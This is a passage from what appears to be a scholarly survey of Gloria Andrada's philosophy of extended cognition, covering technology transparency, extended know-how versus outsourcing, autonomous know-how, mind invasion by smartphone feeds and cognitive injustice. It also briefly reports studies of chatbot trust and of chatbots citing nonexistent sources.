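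The same reasoning explains why Otto should usually accept what his notebook contains. If he read that the museum was on 53rd Street, doubted it and walked somewhere else, there would be no reason to say he believed the entry. This gives automatic acceptance more weight than Andrada gave it in "Mind the notebook", but the two positions are compatible, because Otto can check the entry before going to 53rd Street and still act as someone with that belief would.

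The hypothesis depends on separating the ability to multiply from the ability to multiply with pen and paper, a difference that Smart and colleagues admit is subtle. A sceptic could say that the man has only the second ability and that "he can do long multiplication" is a convenient way of describing it. The mechanism behind his ability might then lie entirely within his body.

The two joint papers are compatible, because one is about what makes technology good to use and the other is about what makes it part of a mind. A navigation app should let a driver keep her eyes on the road whether or not it is part of her mind. *Varieties of Transparency* comes close to the rejected view when it describes transparency as a rough sign that the brain has incorporated a tool. But that passage is about how the brain represents the body, and the brain could represent a hammer as part of the body without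 the hammer becoming part of anyone's thinking.

### A review of *Human-Centered AI*

Andrada returned to the design of AI in 2023 with *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a review for the journal *Metascience*. It discusses *Human-Centered AI* (2022) by Ben Shneiderman, who is known for his work on human-computer interaction. Andrada starts from the idea that AI seems here to stay but can become part of people's lives in different ways. She calls the book a comprehensive introduction to the human-centred approach. Oxford University Press's page for the book quotes her recommending it to engineers, designers, policymakers and philosophers, and saying that novices can read it as well as experts. Publishers choose favourable lines, so the quotation is poor evidence of whether she had reservations.

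### Language models

*Varieties of Transparency* appeared before ChatGPT, and its examples are maps and news feeds. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* (2024), Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues applied the earlier paper's distinction to ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini. They divided reflective transparency differently, into knowing what data a model was trained on and understanding why it gave a particular answer, and found both chatbots badly lacking in each. In August 2023, Heersmink asked both chatbots for a short essay on the extended mind with references, and each cited a publication that does not exist.

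Yet the chatbots were very easy to use, with a simple interface and most answers in plain language. Heersmink and colleagues argue that this ease, along with people's tendency to treat a chatbot like a person, can lead some users to trust it more than they should. When ChatGPT said that Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa* in 1815, only someone who already knew roughly when he lived could see the mistake.

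Andrada and colleagues had postponed the question of trust, though they suggested that a trustworthy system needs some transparency-in-use. Heersmink and colleagues take up the question and view transparency-in-use less favourably. They distinguish trust, which is a user's attitude, from trustworthiness, which depends on how well the system does its job and signals its limits, and they argue that ease of use can raise trust without making the system more trustworthy. Their case rests mostly on philosophical analysis and their own conversations with the chatbots, so it shows how misplaced trust could arise better than it shows how common it is. ChatGPT can now search the web without being told to, which makes some answers easier to check but does not explain why the model gave them.

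Heersmink and colleagues did not adopt transformational transparency, though it seems just as relevant to chatbots. People who regularly have a model write or summarise for them might want to know how this affects their own writing and reading, much as drivers might want to know how navigation systems affect their sense of direction.

Andrada's two co-authors have since written about language models without her, in a paper that does not cite her. For *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built Digital Andy, a chatbot that looks up passages from 58 of Clark's publications before it answers. They concluded that this collection is not part of an extended artificial mind, because the language model plays no part in starting the search.

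## Skills that depend on technology, and who shapes them, 2022 to 2026

Andrada, Smart and Clowes had argued that a man who works smoothly with pen and paper can do long multiplication. Whether he also knows how to do it depends on what know-how is, and philosophers disagree about that. Intellectualists such as Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson think that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way is a way to do it. Anti-intellectualists, who follow Gilbert Ryle, think it is an ability to do the thing intentionally.

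An intellectualist could say that Otto's notebook holds know-how simply because it holds instructions. For an anti-intellectualist, the device would have to be part of an ability, which is harder to picture. Andrada has mostly worked on this second possibility.

### Know-how and outsourcing

In *Extended Knowledge-How* (2016), Carter and Bolesław Czarnecki argued that if anti-intellectualism is right, know-how can extend beyond the body in a very different way from knowledge of facts. They also connected know-how with success that is not accidental.

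In *Extending knowledge-how*, Andrada (2022) objects that their account fails to separate extended know-how from cognitive outsourcing, in which a person leaves a task to a device without the device becoming part of the person's ability. For example, a tourist in Lisbon might type a sentence into a translation app and play the result to a waiter. The tourist gets the dish he wanted, and not by luck, because the app is reliable. Yet few people would say that he knows how to speak Portuguese, even while he is holding the phone.

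Andrada rejects a solution based on how person and device divide the tasks, according to which the tourist does too little of the work. The size of someone's share does seem a poor guide. The tourist could spend ten minutes typing out a menu without understanding it, while a surgeon using a robotic instrument may make only small hand movements and be in full control of the operation. Andrada takes the solution's failure to show how much depends on the person's skill in interacting with the device.

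On her own account, know-how is extended if the ability that a person and a device form together is self-regulated. She draws on cognitive psychology and on anti-intellectualist ideas that go back to Ryle. He pointed out that a well-regulated clock keeps good time without being intelligent, whereas skilled people regulate their own actions and are ready to notice and correct their mistakes. The tourist fails this test because he will not know that the app has ordered the wrong dish until it arrives. A student with intermediate Portuguese who uses the same app comes closer to passing if they spot a stilted phrase and reword it.

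Care therefore has a bigger role than in "Mind the notebook", where Andrada argued that checking a device need not stop it from being part of the mind. Some monitoring is now required for know-how, though a skilled person can presumably do much of it without thinking.

It is less clear who has to do the regulating. A translation app can correct spelling and pick the likelier meaning of an ambiguous word, so the tourist and the app together might catch most errors even if the tourist catches none. If catching errors jointly is enough, outsourcing passes the test too. If the person has to do some of the regulating, someone must specify how much, and the answer will probably be a matter of degree, as it was for Otto's notebook.

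Andrada ends by comparing the practical value of extended know-how with that of outsourcing. One advantage of extended know-how is that a person who can correct a device is better off when it makes a mistake. Zhang (2023), in *Practical knowledge without practical expertise*, views outsourcing more favourably, arguing that people can outsource know-how to experts and that this is plausibly a social kind of cognitive extension that does not depend on the extended mind. Everyday speech seems to support Andrada, since a homeowner with a good plumber knows how to get her boiler fixed but would hardly claim to know how to fix it.

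### Does a skill have to be one's own?

Carter had meanwhile proposed another restriction in his book about radical enhancement. According to Tweedt's review, *Autonomous knowledge*, Carter argues that knowledge must be autonomous, meaning that it comes about through the knower and is not compelled by an external device. He applies this to know-how as well as to facts. For instance, a pianist who plays brilliantly only because an implant moves her fingers might not count as knowing how to play. Robertson (2024) writes in *A Problem for Autonomous Know-How* that Carter requires a person exercising know-how to have a certain grasp of the mechanism by which she acts.

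Young children are a difficult case for the idea that know-how must be autonomous. Most people would say that a three-year-old who can climb stairs knows how to do it, but it is doubtful that she grasps how she does it. In "Does know-how need to be autonomous?" (*Inquiry*, 2024), Andrada finds that Carter avoids the problem by requiring autonomy for enhanced skills but not for unenhanced ones, such as children's ordinary skills. She thinks it would be better to require autonomy for all know-how, and argues that young children can meet the requirement. Robertson is less optimistic about Carter's theory, and argues that Carter's attempt to accommodate less sophisticated agents, which relies on Pritchard's work, does not succeed.

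Equal treatment is attractive because it is hard to see why a skill should face an extra test just because it involves technology. It also fits Andrada's 2021 chapter better than it may seem. She said there that devices may call for a different kind of care from eyes and ears, but the same requirement can take some people more work to meet than others.

It is hard to set the requirement at the right level. If a three-year-old understands enough of what she is doing to meet it, someone with a performance-enhancing implant who has learned roughly what it does might meet it too, and the requirement would then exclude few of the cases that prompted it. A stricter requirement would exclude the child. Andrada also leaves open how owning an ability relates to regulating it, a question she says she hopes to return to. The question matters because an implant could correct the pianist's wrong notes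 without making the playing any more hers.

### The knowledge behind intentional action

When a clown tumbles on purpose, he controls the fall, and someone who trips does not. Many philosophers explain the difference by what the clown knows. In their 2024 *Synthese* paper, Carter and Andrada discuss two versions of this idea:

- If a person does something intentionally, they know that they are doing it. This principle comes from Elizabeth Anscombe.
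- If a person does something intentionally, they know how to do it.

Philosophers who accept these principles have mostly assumed that the knowledge lies wholly in the head. Carter and Andrada argue that this assumption makes both principles too restrictive. They conclude that anyone who explains control through knowledge has good reason to accept that some of that knowledge can lie outside the head. They do not argue for extended cognition itself, and they take no position on Anscombe's principle.

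Under Anscombe's principle, the knowledge involved in a short action seems to be in the head. A tennis player who serves on purpose is aware of serving while she does it, and it seems that only a brain can host such a conscious belief. For a longer action, Carter and Andrada imagine Inga driving from New York to Los Angeles, which takes about 50 hours. She does not think "I am driving to Los Angeles" all the way there. She may not even be thinking about the stretch of road she is on, like a driver in an example from Sarah Paul who signals, turns and opens his garage door on autopilot. If Inga knows throughout what she is doing, some of that knowledge must be stored in memory.

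Inga drives to Los Angeles using a map she has memorised, and Otto makes the same journey using his notebook. He seems to be driving there as intentionally as she is, so if stored knowledge is enough for her, it should be enough for him.

However, the example has a gap, because Anscombe's principle requires Otto to know that he is driving to Los Angeles, and he could remember that while forgetting the route in his notebook, which is to stay on Interstate 70. The example works better for intellectualists about know-how, who require Otto to know a way of getting to Los Angeles, since that is what he has written down. But someone who thinks all knowledge is in the head could reply that Otto does remember one way of getting there, which is to follow the notebook.

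Carter and Andrada need a case about ability for anti-intellectualists, so they describe three decorators who each choose tasteful colours for a museum. Amy is an expert with normal colour vision. Charles is colour-blind, picks at random and gets lucky. Neil is also colour-blind, but he has mastered colour coordination with an "Eyeborg", a device that lets him perceive colours through sound. They base him on Neil Harbisson, a British man who has such a device fixed to his skull and has used it for decades.

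Amy coordinates the colours intentionally and Charles does not. Neil's case seems to be like Amy's, but if a person's abilities depend only on their body, Neil has no ability to coordinate colours and his case is like Charles's. Carter and Andrada therefore propose that a skill can depend partly on an external object, provided the object would count as part of the thinking process under the parity principle.

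A referee for the journal suggested that the Eyeborg might instead be part of Neil's circumstances, as a cockpit is for a pilot. A pilot at home still knows how to land a plane, although she cannot do it there. In reply, Carter and Andrada compare Neil with a man who would be bad at telling colours apart even with an Eyeborg. When neither has the device, Neil still has a skill that the other man lacks, just as Carlos Alcaraz would keep his tennis skill if he were drunk, under water and without a racket. They think the best explanation is that Neil's skill depends partly on his brain and partly on the Eyeborg.

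This comparison seems to favour their opponents, because without the device the two men presumably differ only in what Neil's brain has learned from using it. Few people would say that Alcaraz's racket is part of his skill, either. The comparison with a cochlear implant is more persuasive. If someone has had an implant from birth, it would be odd to deny that it is part of their hearing, and the Eyeborg likewise turns colour into something Neil can perceive. Carter and Andrada accept that an opponent could still coherently hold that only biological organs count.

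Their proposal also relies on the parity principle, although Andrada had criticised philosophers in 2021 for applying it to knowledge. Parity alone may not distinguish Neil from the tourist in Lisbon, because a translator inside the tourist's head would probably seem like part of his thinking. The difference is that Neil can judge the colours he has chosen. Andrada's self-regulation condition would capture this, but the joint paper does not include it in the principle.

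Andrada and Carter continued with "Mind-Technology Problems for Know-How Anti-Intellectualism" (2025), which takes its framework from the volume by Clowes and colleagues. A reply from Tilburg University, *Smart Moral Technologies and Anti-Intellectualism about Abilities*, appeared in October 2025. According to the reply, Andrada and Carter list general questions to ask about an ability and the technology connected with it, including what the relationship consists in and how to evaluate it. The reply sets the framework aside but finds their discussion very helpful for considering smart technologies meant to make people morally better. An obvious worry is that people will outsource moral abilities to such technologies. If an app reminds a father to be patient with his children and he is, he may have become better at being patient, or he may just be relying on the app. The reply also says the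 paper raises, only implicitly, the question of how social and cultural context affects such abilities.

### Mind-wandering and mind invasion

The father chose his app, but people often use devices that serve the purposes of whoever set them up. Andrada discussed this in February 2023 in *Extended Mind-Wandering or Mind Invasion?*, a post for the Brains Blog, which covers the philosophy and science of mind. She was responding to Jelle Bruineberg and Regina Fabry, who had argued that absent-minded smartphone use can be a form of mind-wandering that takes place partly through the phone. Andrada is convinced that extended mind-wandering exists, but doubts that all such phone use qualifies.

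She adapts one of their examples into two versions, both with Amanda queuing for coffee. In the first, her thoughts drift from her cat to a conversation she overheard, climate change and the morning sunlight, until she reaches the counter and orders. In the second, she takes out her phone and checks several apps, where her feed shows her advertisements for green smoothies and plant-based protein bars. She then orders her coffee and other products she had not intended to buy.

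Andrada does not dispute that the second Amanda's thinking extends to her phone, but she questions whether Amanda's mind is wandering. People who let their minds wander move freely among their own thoughts, whereas advertisers, designers and other users have arranged much of what Amanda sees. This may be only a difference of degree, since upbringing and other people influence everybody's thoughts. But Andrada suggests that "mind invasion", Jan Slaby's phrase, may be a better description if others are redirecting Amanda's thinking towards goals that are not hers. She leaves the question open and asks whether one episode could be both mind wandering and mind invasion.

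A poster by the till could also sell Amanda a protein bar, and nobody would call that an invasion of her mind. Andrada's description is more convincing if the phone is part of Amanda's thinking at the time, because the advertiser is then altering that thinking directly, whereas a poster only gives her something to think about. It is therefore important to show that the phone is part of her thinking, which the post takes for granted. Amanda hardly regulates what her feed shows her, so she would have no extended skill by the standard of *Extending knowledge-how*, but Andrada proposed that standard for know-how, and thinking can extend without being skilful.

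If Andrada is right, extending someone's cognition can be bad for that person. The usual examples, such as Otto and his notebook, make this easy to miss because Otto writes the notebook himself and nobody else profits from what he reads in it.

### Changing one's own mind

People also steer their own thoughts, and Andrada's second Brains Blog post, from October 2023, is about how they do it. It comments on *The Tinkering Mind* (2022) by Tillmann Vierkant, who asks what part intentional action plays in forming beliefs. People cannot simply decide to believe that it is raining, because beliefs follow evidence, and some philosophers conclude that forming a belief is passive. Pamela Hieronymi thinks it is a kind of activity, but not an intentional one, and that people can only manage their minds from outside when they act intentionally.

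In *Tinkering extended minds*, Andrada explains Vierkant's argument for extended cognition. Vierkant accepts that intentional mental actions affect beliefs only indirectly, and calls these actions tinkering. Working through an argument in one's head is then much like working through it on paper, because both set up conditions in which a belief may change. If doing it in one's head is a mental action, then by parity doing it on paper seems to be one too.

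Andrada welcomes this as an original argument for extended cognition, but asks why it matters whether an influence is direct. Direct evaluation might feel different, because evaluating evidence feels automatic. It might also be faster, as Vierkant suggests when he describes training oneself into a belief as slow. She thinks neither difference would make direct evaluation fundamentally different in kind, and that it might just be the last step in a causal chain.

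Hieronymi's supporters could also answer by appealing to reasons. Someone who looks out of the window and concludes that it is raining is responding to evidence, whereas someone who trains himself to believe that his team will win could succeed whatever the evidence was. This is a difference in kind that does not depend on speed or feeling. But it does not help Vierkant exclude paper from the core of thinking, since a person can respond to evidence while writing.

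Andrada also raises the related objection that if tools only manage beliefs indirectly, the real thinking still happens in an unextended core. She calls this a missed opportunity for a supporter of extended cognition. She admits that playing down directness could lead to the view that people can believe things at will.

Her argument has a consequence for self-control. Vierkant distinguishes resisting a temptation by willpower from arranging one's surroundings to avoid it, for instance by leaving a phone in another room. Andrada asks why arranging one's surroundings should count as indirect control if both are forms of cognitive control, and suggests that we stop modelling willpower on the impassive stoic. Whether or not it is called indirect, control through one's surroundings depends more on other people, because an app's designers can make the app harder to put away.

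### Cognitive injustice

Andrada's seminar talk *Cognitive Injustice*, based on joint work with Richard Menary, starts from enculturation, the process of learning from one's culture, which begins long before a person uses a phone. If unjust power relations run through a culture, learning from it can harm people as thinkers. Andrada and Menary introduce the term "cognitive injustice" to describe how social injustice and enculturation can together damage people's cognitive abilities.

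Cognitive injustice concerns people's cognitive abilities. A girl who grows up hearing that mathematics is for boys might practise less and become worse at it than she would otherwise have been. The idea differs from epistemic injustice, a better-known concept that the philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced for wrongs done to people as knowers. If police disbelieve a truthful witness because of her race, they wrong her, though her memory and judgement may be good.

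"Otherwise" is a difficult word here because, on Andrada's view, nobody develops such abilities outside a culture. To call the result harmful, she and Menary need something to compare it with, perhaps what the same girl could have learned under fairer conditions. They also need to distinguish abilities that injustice has damaged from abilities that are merely different. Without that distinction, they could end up describing disadvantaged people as worse thinkers for not matching a privileged norm. Andrada warned against a similar mistake about bodies in her 2020 paper.

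Between March and November 2023, she gave talks called "Cognitive Injustice" in Braga, Valencia, Boulder, Cuernavaca and Utrecht, one of them in Spanish, according to her Ciência Vitae entry. The Boulder talk was at a conference for the 25th anniversary of "The Extended Mind". Her research contract in Lisbon, on a related theme, was titled "The distribution of Cognitive Abilities: 4E Cognition and Epistemic (in)Justice". "4E" stands for embodied, embedded, enactive and extended, four ways in which philosophers have argued that thinking involves more than the brain.

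In January 2024 Andrada gave a talk in Seville called "Body Image Perception as Cognitive Injustice: The Case of Filters in Social Media". Her CV gives only the title, which suggests that she was applying the idea of cognitive injustice to how people perceive their own bodies. The title doesn't indicate what harm she attributes to filters or what evidence she used.

### Technologies of the mind

Her Ramón y Cajal project at CSIC brings enculturation and technology together. CSIC's Instituto de Filosofía lists the project's title in its 2025 programme but does not describe the project there.

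Her PhilPeople profile is a little more specific. It lists her current topics as cognitive development and how culture influences perception and emotion, especially through generative AI, augmented reality and other digital technologies, but it gives no thesis about any of them. Many social media filters are a simple form of augmented reality, since they alter a live image of the user's face, so the Seville talk may have been an early part of this work.
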